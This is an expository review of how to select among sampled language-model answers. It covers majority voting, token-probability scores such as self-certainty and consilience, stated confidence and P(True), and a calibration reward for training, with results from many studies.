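The study used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without long reasoning. Both modes use the same parameters, so any difference between them must come from the reasoning rather than from training. Each model answered questions from five benchmarks eight times in each mode.

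With reasoning on, wrong samples agreed with each other more often in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the smaller model's index rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so it didn't occur just because reasoning leaves the harder questions unsolved.

This would make voting worse if nothing else changed. But reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of questions with fewer than half the samples correct fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. On the other 86 percent, at least half the samples are correct, so a wrong answer can at most tie. Reasoning models therefore have fewer questions on which the vote can fail, but their errors on those questions are harder to outvote. Althoubi looked for direct harm to voting by counting how often the vote was right when only a minority of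 samples were. This happened in 9.8 percent of such cases for reasoning models and 14.4 percent for the others, but the difference is too uncertain to show whether reasoning makes the vote less reliable in these cases.

Ma and Zhang used a different method to measure how consistently a model repeats a wrong answer. After each 16-sample vote on contest questions, they drew eight more samples from the same model. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new samples repeated the wrong answer in 31 percent of cases, so a strongly favored error explains about a third of the failures. In another 60 percent, no answer appeared at least five times, which means the model had no stable answer.

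The same wrong answer repeats much more in *diffusion* language models, which start with a response made of blanks and fill it in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. *Test-Time Scaling for Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Aware Remasking* (2026) describes a test with one such model, LLaDA-8B. On 45 percent of the GSM8K questions in the test, the same wrong answer appeared in at least 24 of 32 new samples, and on 15 percent it appeared in all 32.

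The researchers chose these questions because the model failed to solve them within 100 samples, so the percentages don't show how common such repetition is on GSM8K as a whole. The percentages also reflect the model's failure to produce correct answers more than a failure of voting to select them. Even among these questions, more than half had no wrong answer that appeared in at least 24 of the 32 samples.

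There is less evidence on stronger commercial models. Bahuguna cites a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90 percent of finance questions correctly. Of the errors, 60 percent had a consistency score of at least 0.8 across different wordings of the question. Because the study reworded questions instead of sampling the same prompt repeatedly, the result doesn't give the models' modal ceiling. It does suggest that a highly accurate model can still repeat the errors it makes.

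### Concentration is different from dependence

A model can draw every sample independently and still return the same wrong answer most of the time, because its answer distribution is concentrated on that answer. Similarly, a loaded die may land on six in 70 percent of rolls even though each roll is independent of the others. People often call samples that repeat an error "correlated" or "not independent", which can confuse a concentrated distribution with dependence between samples.

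Samples are dependent when seeing one helps you predict the next, even if you already know the probability of each answer. Suppose a system fetches a document at random before answering a yes-or-no question. Each sample is right 80 percent of the time with a good document and 30 percent of the time with a bad one. Both kinds are equally likely, so a sample is right 55 percent of the time on average.

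If all samples share one document, a large vote is right only when the document is good, which is half the time. If the system fetches a new document for each sample, each sample is independently right 55 percent of the time, and the vote's accuracy approaches 100 percent as samples are added. Aksu proves more generally that when votes between a right and a wrong answer share a cause, the error rate of a large vote approaches the probability that the cause pushes accuracy below one half.

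The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can be such a shared cause. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding (2026) in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority vote from 50 to 29 percent. This suggests that some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content.

In ordinary repeated sampling from a fixed prompt, dependence is close to zero. Bay and Yearick checked this with five separate runs of 256 samples on each MATH-500 problem. If samples within a run had influenced each other, the success rate on a problem would have varied between runs more than chance would explain. They found a correlation of 0.0007. The vote still leveled off at 45 percent, so concentration caused the plateau.

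They found a much larger correlation, 0.40, when they pooled all the problems. This arises because two attempts at an easy problem are both likely to be right and two attempts at a hard one are both likely to be wrong. A standard formula from survey statistics converts a correlation $\rho$ into an effective number of independent samples:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.40$, the effective sample size can't exceed 2.5, however many samples are drawn. This limit matters when estimating a model's average accuracy, for which new problems are more informative than more samples of the old ones. A vote on a single problem can keep improving after two or three samples.

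Redrawing whatever the samples share removes the dependence between them. If the model favors a wrong answer, drawing more independent samples won't fix this, so the system has to change the distribution itself, for example by using a different prompt, a tool or another model. In the diffusion study, changing the order in which the model filled in the blanks let it solve 4 to 19 percent of the questions that 100 earlier samples had failed to solve.

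A higher temperature might also help. It doesn't change which tokens are most probable at any step, but it can change the ranking of the final answers, because each answer's probability is a sum over many responses. Bay and Yearick predict that settings with more varied answers will have a higher modal ceiling, but they have not tested this. More variety would help only if the correct answer overtook the leading wrong one. Weighting votes by confidence might also change the winner. If developers train models on majority answers, as Wang and colleagues suggested, the training data will include any majority answers that are wrong.

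### When no two outputs match

A plain vote is no better than a random pick for essays, letters and most computer programs, because no two texts match. Wang and colleagues noted this limit and suggested that voting could extend to free text, given a good measure of whether two responses agree or contradict each other.

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) uses the model itself as that measure. The system draws several responses, puts them into one new prompt, and instructs the model to select the one most consistent with the others. It returns that response unchanged. The method can also handle mathematical answers in formats that a program can't easily compare.

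This relies on the model's judgment instead of a count, and the model may miss a contradiction between two long responses or choose one for its style. Each additional sample also makes the prompt longer.

Choosing the most consistent response can fail in the same way as voting, even if consistency is judged perfectly. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) points out that the most consistent response can still be false if the model is systematically biased, because nothing in the procedure checks the responses against outside facts. If the coat shop asked for a letter explaining its new price, and three of five drafts wrongly said that the two percentages cancel, the most consistent letter would probably be one of those three.

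## Do token probabilities pick out the correct samples?

A selector can use token probabilities to score each sample separately, even for essays and programs, which rarely match closely enough for a vote. It can also pick a correct answer that only one sample reached.

### Three formulas

Suppose a response has $n$ tokens and the vocabulary has $V$. Let $p_i(j)$ be the probability of token $j$ at step $i$, and let $y_i$ be the token that the sampler picked at that step. The simplest score is the average log-probability:

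$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(y_i)$$

A response scores well if the model gave high probability to its tokens. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 97 percent adds −0.03 to the sum, and one with a probability of 1 percent adds −4.6. Dividing by $n$ keeps long responses from scoring lower just because they have more tokens, but it also makes isolated slips harder to detect. In a 200-token response, replacing a 97 percent token with a 1 percent one lowers the average by only about 0.02. Perplexity, another common score, is the exponential of minus this average, so the response with the lowest perplexity also has the highest average log-probability.

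Entropy uses the whole distribution at each step instead of only the sampled token:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_i(j)\log p_i(j)$$

The entropy $H_i$ of the next-token distribution is zero if one token has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, $\log V$, if all tokens are equally likely. A selector returns the response with the lowest average entropy. This score is closely related to the log-probability score, because if the sampler draws from the same distribution, the expected log-probability of the next token is exactly $-H_i$. Both scores favor responses with steps where one token is much more likely than the rest.

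Self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues introduced, also uses the whole distribution but gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight:

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_i(j)\big)$$

At each step, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the model's distribution, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows without limit as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero.

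### Two distributions that the scores rank differently

A made-up example with a four-token vocabulary shows how much the choice of formula matters. At one step, the model splits nearly all the probability evenly between two tokens and gives almost none to the other two. At another step, it strongly favors one token but gives about 3 percent to each of the other three.

| | Split between two | One favorite |
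|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.5, 0.49998, 0.00001, 0.00001 | 0.9, 0.0334, 0.0333, 0.0333 |
| Log-probability of the top token | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Self-certainty | 4.72 | 1.19 |

Log-probability and entropy indicate higher confidence at the step where one token is clearly the most likely, but self-certainty indicates far higher confidence at the step where the probability is split between tokens.

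Self-certainty depends almost entirely on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. In the split distribution, each of the two likely tokens contributes −0.17 and each of the two unlikely ones contributes 2.53. If the unlikely tokens became ten times less likely, self-certainty would rise from 4.72 to 5.87, even though sampling would barely change. In a more realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the most likely token has only 1/100,000 of the weight in the average.

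Self-certainty doesn't penalize a model for splitting its probability between two likely tokens. This is an advantage when the tokens are "so" and "therefore", because the split doesn't reflect uncertainty about the mathematics. But the score would be just as high if the tokens were "75" and "80" at the point where the model states the price of the coat.

Rewriting the formula in terms of logits shows what the score measures. When one token dominates, self-certainty at a step is approximately

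$$z_{\text{top}} - \bar z - \log V$$

where $z_{\text{top}}$ is the highest logit and $\bar z$ is the average over the vocabulary. It is roughly the distance from the favorite to a typical token.

Many later studies average $-\log p$ over only the $K$ most probable tokens, because storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step takes a lot of space and commercial services don't provide them. This can reverse the full formula's ranking. With $K = 2$, for example, the split distribution scores 0.69 and the one with a single favorite scores 1.75. Kang and colleagues used the whole vocabulary, while the newer studies below use the top 20 or the top 5, so they don't all test quite the same measure.

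### Best-of-N with self-certainty

Kang and colleagues drew 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.6 and selected the one with the highest self-certainty. They excluded responses without a readable answer. For a fair baseline, they took the first remaining response, which amounts to a random pick among the valid samples. They repeated the experiment five times on GSM8K, LiveBench-Math, the competition problems in MATH, and CRUXEval-O, which asks what a short Python program will output.

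| Benchmark | Samples | First valid answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64 | 82.08% | 88.90% | 90.99% |
| MATH | 64 | 49.09% | 56.70% | 63.40% |
| CRUXEval-O | 64 | 42.93% | 45.83% | 50.42% |
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 17.66% | 22.01% | 26.25% |

Self-certainty beat a random pick on all four benchmarks, so for this model it carried information about which sample was right. On MATH it gained 7.6 points over a random pick, while the vote gained 14.3. It also improved less with extra samples. Going from 8 samples to 64 raised its accuracy on MATH from 54.63 to 56.70 percent, while the vote's accuracy rose from 58.60 to 63.40 percent. When answers could be counted, counting them worked better than choosing the most confident response. Kang and colleagues recommend combining the two.

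The order was the same with a reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On medium-difficulty MATH problems with 64 samples, the first valid answer was right 81.43 percent of the time, the most self-certain response 84.08 percent and the vote 87.62 percent. These figures come from a single run.

Kang and colleagues also compared self-certainty with perplexity, entropy and related measures on LiveBench-Math. Perplexity did well with few samples, but self-certainty was the only measure whose results kept improving up to 64 samples. Part of the reason was that responses with low perplexity had often failed, for example by repeating themselves or stopping early. Once a model starts repeating a sentence, each further word is easy to predict. Self-certainty gave these failed responses low scores.

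In the paper's histogram of self-certainty scores, correct responses have a higher average score than incorrect ones. But the histogram pools different questions, so the selection results in the table are better evidence that self-certainty separates correct responses from incorrect ones.

### Programs, and the effect of length

These scores are a more natural fit for code generation, where voting doesn't work. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, Kang and colleagues found that the program with the highest self-certainty was correct more often than the one from greedy decoding, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. Accuracy rose with the number of samples. On both models, self-certainty also beat universal self-consistency, which did worse than greedy decoding on Llama. Both methods still fell far short of coverage on Llama.

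A selector for free text should not favor a response just because it is long or short. When Kang and colleagues plotted each score against response length on LiveBench-Math, every measure except self-certainty gave higher scores to longer responses. Self-certainty was nearly unrelated to length, which they consider the main reason for its better results.

*Maximizing Prefix-Confidence at Test-Time Efficiently Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Otth, Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing the most self-certain response made Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, less accurate. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 47.3 percent for the model by itself, 45.2 percent when choosing from 8 responses, and 43.3 percent when choosing from 16. Accuracy fell slightly even on GSM8K, where the Llama model had gained almost 7 points. Otth and colleagues suspect that differences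 in length distort the scores, but they did not test this. The loss could also come from wrong responses with extreme scores, which become more common as the number of samples grows.

### Results on newer models

Most of these models date from 2024. Zhou and colleagues tested five newer models, each of which answered every question 512 times. The table gives each model's within-question AUROC, averaged over the study's three benchmarks. Self-certainty here uses the top 20 tokens. The last column uses the log-probability of the most probable token at each step, whether or not the sampler picked it.

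| Model | Self-certainty | Negative entropy | Top token's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.672 | 0.499 | 0.493 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.655 | 0.666 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.501 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.573 | 0.482 | 0.471 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.510 | 0.508 |

Entropy did about as well as chance on four of the five models. On the two Qwen models, self-certainty did clearly better on the same responses. Their correct responses therefore differed from the incorrect ones in how far the alternatives fell below the most probable token, rather than in how probable that token was. Zhou and colleagues also varied which alternative they compared with the most probable token. As they went from the third most probable token to the hundredth, AUROC rose by about 0.03 for the Qwen models but barely changed for the Gemma models. On Gemma 4 E4B, all the scores worked about equally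 well, so a developer can't assume that the best formula for one model will be the best for another.

Even the highest self-certainty AUROC, 0.672, captures only about a third of the headroom by the two-sample formula, and an AUROC of 0.529 captures about 6 percent. In both families with two sizes, the smaller model had the higher value. If this pattern held generally, self-certainty would be less useful for selection in larger models, but two pairs of models are weak evidence, and a stronger model's mixed questions differ from a weaker model's.

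### Digits and punctuation score higher than words

These scores also depend on the kind of text a response contains. Zhou and colleagues sorted billions of tokens by type and found that self-certainty, averaged across models, was 11.7 for words, 15.3 for punctuation and formatting, 16.4 for mathematical symbols and 19.5 for digits. In words split into two tokens, the second token scored 18.2 and the first scored 12.2, because the beginning of a word leaves few ways to finish it.

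One of the five answers to the coat question consists almost entirely of digits and symbols ("80 × 1.25 × 0.75 = 80 × 0.9375 = 75"). Another is a verbal argument that a rise and a cut of the same size leave the price unchanged. At the average values, replacing a tenth of a response's words with digits raises its self-certainty by about 0.8. This difference in form would favor the calculation, which is correct, but it would favor a calculation with a mistake in it about as much.

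The form of the text adds noise to the scores but does not explain most of their weakness. Zhou and colleagues gave the four types equal weight in each response, using the logit gap, which behaves almost identically to self-certainty. Within-question AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.02 on four models and fell slightly on the fifth. Leaving out digits improved the average by less than 0.01. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, point to a deeper problem. They found that such scores select almost as well when computed without the links between reasoning steps.

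### The end of a response is more informative

A reasoning model's response can be thousands of tokens long, and averaging over all of them gives early and late tokens equal weight. Zhou and colleagues therefore scored parts of each response separately, again using the logit gap.

| Part of the response | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.500 |
| Whole response | 0.615 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.626 |
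| Last 5 percent | 0.651 |

For all five models, the first 1,000 tokens were no better than chance at picking out the correct samples for a given question, with values from 0.489 to 0.514. They did show which questions would be hard for the model.

Using only the last 1,000 tokens instead of the whole response helps slightly on average, but the effect varies considerably. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC rose from 0.529 to 0.584, while for Gemma 4 26B it fell from 0.568 to 0.533. The largest gain was for entropy, which rose from 0.532 to 0.589. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also reports that, on GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice test MMLU, later parts of the response generally separated correct from incorrect reasoning better.

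The final answer's tokens alone reached an AUROC of 0.633, perhaps because a model assigns higher probability to a right number than to a wrong one. But the result hardly changed when Zhou and colleagues removed the final answer from the last 1,000 tokens, so the surrounding text, in which the model writes up its solution, must carry similar information.

### The most confident of 64 samples

Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, tested how often the highest-scoring sample is correct. They generated 256 responses per question, repeatedly drew 64 at random, and returned the highest-scoring one each time. The tasks were recent LiveCodeBench problems, the HMMT mathematics contest and GPQA Diamond. Their version of self-certainty uses the top 5 tokens. The last column in the table is their own method.

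| Task and model | Single sample | Self-certainty | Last 2,048 tokens only | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 65.7% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 69.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B | 80.2% | 79.0% | 76.7% | 81.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 47.8% | 54.9% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Next-80B | 55.3% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 58.7% |
| HMMT, GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5% | 68.0% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
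| HMMT, Qwen3-Next-80B | 52.6% | 45.3% | 47.3% | 52.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-OSS-20B | 71.8% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-Next-80B | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.6% | 65.2% |

In seven of the eight rows, picking one response at random worked better than picking the most self-certain of 64, though sometimes only slightly. The exception is the smallest model tested. Scoring only the end of the response did not solve the problem, although Zhou and colleagues found the most information there.

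The distribution of the scores suggests why. On LiveCodeBench as a whole, GPT-OSS-120B's correct programs had higher average confidence than its wrong ones. On problems it solved less than 20 percent of the time, the wrong programs had the higher average, at 9.03 compared with 8.79 for the correct ones. The wrong programs' scores also varied more, with a long tail that reached the highest scores, as in the earlier invented example. With GPT-OSS-20B, best-of-N accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose at first as Kong and colleagues added samples, then fell sharply.

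These results seem to contradict the LiveCodeBench results from Kang and colleagues, who used older models, compared with greedy decoding instead of an average sample, and computed self-certainty over the whole vocabulary. The gain for the small distilled model in the table is consistent with their findings. For GPT-OSS-20B, however, Zhou and colleagues found almost no within-question signal, and Kong and colleagues found almost no benefit from using it on GPQA Diamond. Self-certainty can evidently help some models and fail on others, so anyone using it has to test it on their own model.

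### Subtracting the confidence at the start

Kong and colleagues argue that high confidence means different things at different points in a response. Near the end, it can mean that the reasoning has settled the question. Near the start, it can mean that the model has committed itself to one approach before considering others. Their score, consilience, rewards the first and penalizes the second:

$$S = C_{\text{final}} - \alpha\, C_{\text{initial}}$$

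Here $C_{\text{final}}$ is the average token confidence over the last 20 percent of the reasoning, and $C_{\text{initial}}$ is the average over 20 percent near the beginning. The calculation skips the first 5 percent because all responses to a question begin similarly. It also leaves out the final answer when the model separates it from the reasoning. The weight $\alpha$ is 3.

In one example, Qwen3-Next-80B wrote 128 programs for a problem about tree paths with no repeated values, and only 4 were correct. In the response with the highest average confidence, the model immediately assumed that the search should stop at the first repeated value, and it never revised that assumption. The resulting program misses valid paths beyond that value. In the response with the highest consilience, the model used the first 2,048 tokens to consider where a valid path could begin, and the program was correct.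 Average confidence over those tokens was 5.56, compared with 11.27 for the other response.

In the table, consilience beats a single sample in seven of eight rows, usually by 1 to 5 points. Kong and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the window size on LiveCodeBench with the Qwen model, so that row isn't an independent test. The result also depends on leaving the final program out of the calculation. When they included it, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench dropped from 69.7 to 62.2 percent, below that of a single sample. They regard the answer as noise because it mostly repeats what the reasoning has already established. Zhou and colleagues found answer tokens useful, but their answers were numbers and letters rather than whole programs.

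On problems with a success rate under 20 percent, consilience had an AUROC of 0.61 for the Qwen model and 0.62 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for average confidence. These figures seem to pool all the hard problems, which can still differ in difficulty, so comparing responses to the same problem is safer. In that comparison, confidence on LiveCodeBench rose more in correct responses than in wrong ones, by an average of 0.077 for both models, with 95 percent intervals that exclude zero. On GPQA Diamond, the difference was 0.036 and its interval just included zero.

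The method also helped with tasks that take many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Kong and colleagues sampled 32 versions of each large edit and used consilience to choose one. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate rose from 23.0 to 26.9 percent, and Qwen3-Coder-Next's rose from 65.3 to 67.3 percent.

### Is a confident start good or bad?

Otth and colleagues choose the most confident opening and complete only that one. Their method draws 8 or 16 openings of 32 tokens each and picks the one whose token log-probabilities have the highest sum. All openings have the same length, so length can't bias the choice. With 16 openings, average accuracy rose from 47.3 to 50.1 percent. A vote of eight full responses reached 51.1 percent but took 85 seconds per question, compared with 19 for their method.

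Almost all of the gain came from three small sets of contest problems. Accuracy rose by half a point on GSM8K and fell slightly on MATH-500. It rose from 10.0 to 16.7 percent on the 2024 AIME contest (two more questions out of 30) and from 13.3 to 16.7 percent on the 2025 contest (one more). Repeating the runs doesn't strengthen this evidence much, because new runs on the same 30 questions don't show how the method would do on others. The example openings in the paper mostly restate the problem or announce a plan, so the method may be choosing a style of opening that suits this model.

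*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) extends the idea to the whole response. At each step, the system draws several possible next steps and keeps the one with the highest self-certainty. In several comparisons with Qwen and Llama models, this matched or beat majority voting while using a similar number of tokens.

There are thus three findings about early confidence that seem to conflict:

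| Source | Part scored | Score | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otth and colleagues | First 32 tokens | Total log-probability | Choosing the most confident opening raised average accuracy |
| Kong and colleagues | 20 percent of the response, after the first 5 percent | Average over the top 5 tokens | On hard problems, correct responses start less confident |
| Zhou and colleagues | First 1,000 tokens | Logit gap | No relation to correctness within a question |

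Kong and colleagues attribute the conflict to problem difficulty. They suggest that a confident start is a good sign on easy problems, but on hard ones it shows that the model has settled on an approach too soon. Their own results fit this explanation, since consilience made no real difference on the easiest third of LiveCodeBench problems and helped on the rest. But the explanation doesn't fit the results from Otth and colleagues, whose model gained most on contests where it was right only 10 to 13 percent of the time and little on the easy sets.

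The choice of tokens is a better explanation. Kong and colleagues skip the first 5 percent of each response. In any response longer than 640 tokens, that is at least 32 tokens, which includes everything Otth and colleagues score. Otth and colleagues therefore compare the wording of the first sentence or two, while Kong and colleagues compare how the model explores the problem afterwards. The models also differ greatly, from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes short solutions to a 120-billion-parameter model that reasons at length.

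The chance-level result from Zhou and colleagues averages over questions of all difficulties, so a positive relation on easy questions and a negative one on hard questions could cancel out. Another reason the result is compatible with consilience is that a score can be useful as a baseline even if it doesn't predict correctness by itself, as four invented samples for one question show.

| Sample | Confidence at the start | Confidence at the end | Rise |
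|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Correct | 14 | 17 | 3 |
| Wrong | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong | 14 | 15 | 1 |

The AUROC is 0.5 for confidence at the start, 0.75 for confidence at the end and 1 for the rise from start to end. Two of the samples might have higher confidence scores throughout just because they contain more digits, and subtracting the starting confidence removes that difference. If this is how consilience works, a low start isn't a sign of good reasoning, and the exploration explanation would be wrong even though the method helps.

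Two other studies related to this dispute measure something different. They interrupt a model's reasoning at various points and estimate how strongly the model already favors its eventual answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) found that when a model takes a shortcut and uses the rest of its reasoning to justify the answer, it tends to favor that answer strongly from early on. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 100 responses to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. It found shortcuts in 31 of the 83 responses in which confidence in the answer did not build up steadily (37.3 percent), and in only two of the 17 in which it did (11.8 percent). Early commitment to an answer may well be a warning sign, but these results don't show that high token probabilities at the start are one too, because a model can write a very predictable first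 paragraph before it favors any answer.

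## Does asking the model how sure it is help it choose?

Token probabilities measure how predictable a response's text is, and a wrong argument can be very predictable. Asking the model how sure it is of its answer might bring out information that token probabilities don't capture. Asking also works for essays and programs.

### Two ways of asking

The simplest way is to request a number. For the coat question, the prompt could end like this:

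> Work out the price step by step and write it on its own line. Below it, write how likely your answer is to be correct, from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues use a prompt of this kind. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead shows the model its earlier answer and has it choose one of ten phrases rather than a number, without explaining its choice. "Better than even" stands for a probability between 50 and 60 percent, and "Almost certain" for one above 90 percent.

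P(True), the probability the model gives to "True", comes from a true-or-false question:

> Question: [the coat problem]
> Proposed answer: 80 dollars
> Is the proposed answer true or false?

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, trace the method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who showed that a language model can be prompted to estimate whether its own outputs are true.

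P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, so two samples rarely tie. A stated number is sampled text, so the same finished answer might get 0.9 on one draw and 0.8 on the next. Many different answers might also all get 0.9.

### Few distinct values, many ties

Models tend to use only a small part of the confidence scale. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three small commercial models graded educational assessments and stated their confidence in each grade. Gemini Lite used only three distinct confidence values and had an AUROC of 0.678, while GPT Nano used 36 and had an AUROC of 0.757. Claude Haiku's AUROC was 0.857. These AUROCs are pooled, so they are based on comparisons between grades for different pieces of work.

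Ties hurt a selector more than they hurt a pooled AUROC, because the selector has to pick at random among the tied samples. Suppose half of a model's samples for a question are correct, and the model rates every sample either 9 or 10 out of 10. The model gives 90 percent of the correct samples a 10, but it also gives a 10 to 70 percent of the wrong ones. When a selector compares a correct sample with a wrong one, the correct one scores higher 27 percent of the time, the wrong one scores higher 7 percent of the time, and they tie 66 percent of the time. The within-question AUROC is 0.27 + 0.66/2 = 0.60.

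Best-of-N is then right 55 percent of the time with two samples. With a thousand samples, hundreds will score 10, and a random pick among them is right 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56 percent of the time. The extra 998 samples raise accuracy by about one percentage point.

The prompt affects how much of a confidence scale a model uses. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open-weight models, which rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. Smaller models without instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests) often gave mostly 8s or 10s. If the worked examples in the prompt all had the same confidence score, the models' own scores bunched together. Examples with two adjacent scores, such as 5 and 6, worked better.

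The tone of a prompt also affects the model's stated confidence, which rose after criticism of its earlier answers, after praise, and after an irrelevant remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster. An equal rise for every sample wouldn't change the choice, but scores already near 10 have little room to rise, so more samples will probably tie.

Stated confidence was also only weakly correlated with the probability the models gave to their chosen option, with an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions. A stated 9 therefore doesn't mean that the model gave the option a 90 percent probability. The weak correlation isn't necessarily bad for selection, since stated confidence would add no information if it merely repeated the token probabilities.

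### Endorsing an answer it has just argued for

A model usually states its confidence after a page of reasoning toward the answer, and it computes that confidence from the text it has written. If a response has just explained, incorrectly, that a 25 percent rise and a 25 percent cut cancel, a high stated confidence naturally follows the answer "80 dollars".

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how judges respond to such explanations. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged answers to questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, first without and then with the explanation of the model that gave the answer. When a judge had correctly rejected a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3, it rejected the answer again only 27.5 percent of the time after reading the explanation. For wrong answers from the much smaller Tulu 3.1-8B, judges did so 83.5 percent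 of the time. The stronger model's explanations for wrong answers were apparently far more convincing.

The judges here were different models, so this doesn't directly test whether a model endorses its own answers. They could also reason briefly before the first verdict but not before the second, which may explain part of the change. But if a wrong explanation can mislead a judge from another company, it can probably also mislead the model that wrote it. One precaution is to show only the final answer in the follow-up question, though this also hides any mistakes visible in the reasoning.

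### Tests on small models

Zhu and colleagues also tested selection directly. For each of three models, they drew five responses to each MATH-500 question and returned the one with the highest score. All five responses answer the same question, so the result depends only on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones within that question.

| Choice among five responses | Llama 3.1-8B | Tulu 3.1-8B | OLMo 2-7B |
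|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.0% | 44.6% | 31.0% |
| Highest P(True) | 47.0% | 53.4% | 35.0% |
| Most reasoning steps | 42.0% | 48.6% | 34.8% |

P(True) beat a random pick on all three models, but on OLMo, choosing the response with the most steps worked almost as well without asking the model anything. Stated confidence did worse than P(True) on Llama, where choosing the response with the highest number gave 39.8 percent, 3.2 points below a random pick. Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that P(True) ranked samples of the same question better than stated confidence did.

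Sakai and colleagues found the opposite for P(True) with a smaller model. Qwen3-1.7B answered each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 128 times. The researchers split each question's samples into 16 groups of eight and took the most common answer from each group, which gave 192,512 answers. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.472, slightly worse than chance. Among the quarter of answers with the highest P(True), 32.1 percent were correct, compared with 35.4 percent overall.

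This AUROC is pooled, and nearly all of its pairs compare answers to different questions. It therefore doesn't contradict the table above or show that P(True) would pick wrong samples more often than chance. Sakai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a small model at a high temperature (here 1.5) writes wrong answers that sound confident and then approves them when asked. Approving its own answers wouldn't be enough to explain the figure, because a model that approved them all equally would have an AUROC of 0.5. A lower AUROC means that the model tended to approve wrong answers more strongly than right ones.

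Averaging P(True) over the eight samples in a group raised the AUROC to 0.614. Averaging removes noise but doesn't usually reverse the direction of a relationship, so the 0.472 may partly reflect how the single scores were distributed. A score based only on how much the eight answers agreed did better than the average, reaching 0.704 without any extra call to the model.

Zhang and colleagues report the most favorable result for stated confidence. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answer each question in eight classification tasks 16 times.

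| Vote | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain vote, no confidence requested | 73.1% |
| Three levels of confidence, weighted 3, 2 and 1 | 75.3% |
| Score from 0 to 10 as the weight | 78.3% |

The votes are among samples of the same question, so this experiment also tests selection rather than a pooled comparison. The finer scale also did better, as expected if ties are a problem. But the three rows use different prompts and therefore different samples, so the gain could come from better answers under the confidence prompts rather than from the weights. Only a plain vote over the same scored samples would separate the two. In the same study, removing the confidence request didn't change the accuracy of the open-weight models, which makes a prompt effect less likely, but GPT-4.1 nano was not one of them. Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration.

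### Training a model to report its confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a program scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. A method called RLCR adds a penalty for misplaced confidence. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

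$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

A wrong answer costs 0.81 with a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.04 with a confidence of 0.2. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, its average reward works out to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The maximum, $p^2$, also rises with $p$, so the model still gains by solving more problems. Wu and colleagues derive the same reward by imagining users who accept an answer only if the confidence is above some threshold, then averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They had first tried putting the threshold in the prompt and training the model to decline when its confidence was lower, but the threshold had little effect.

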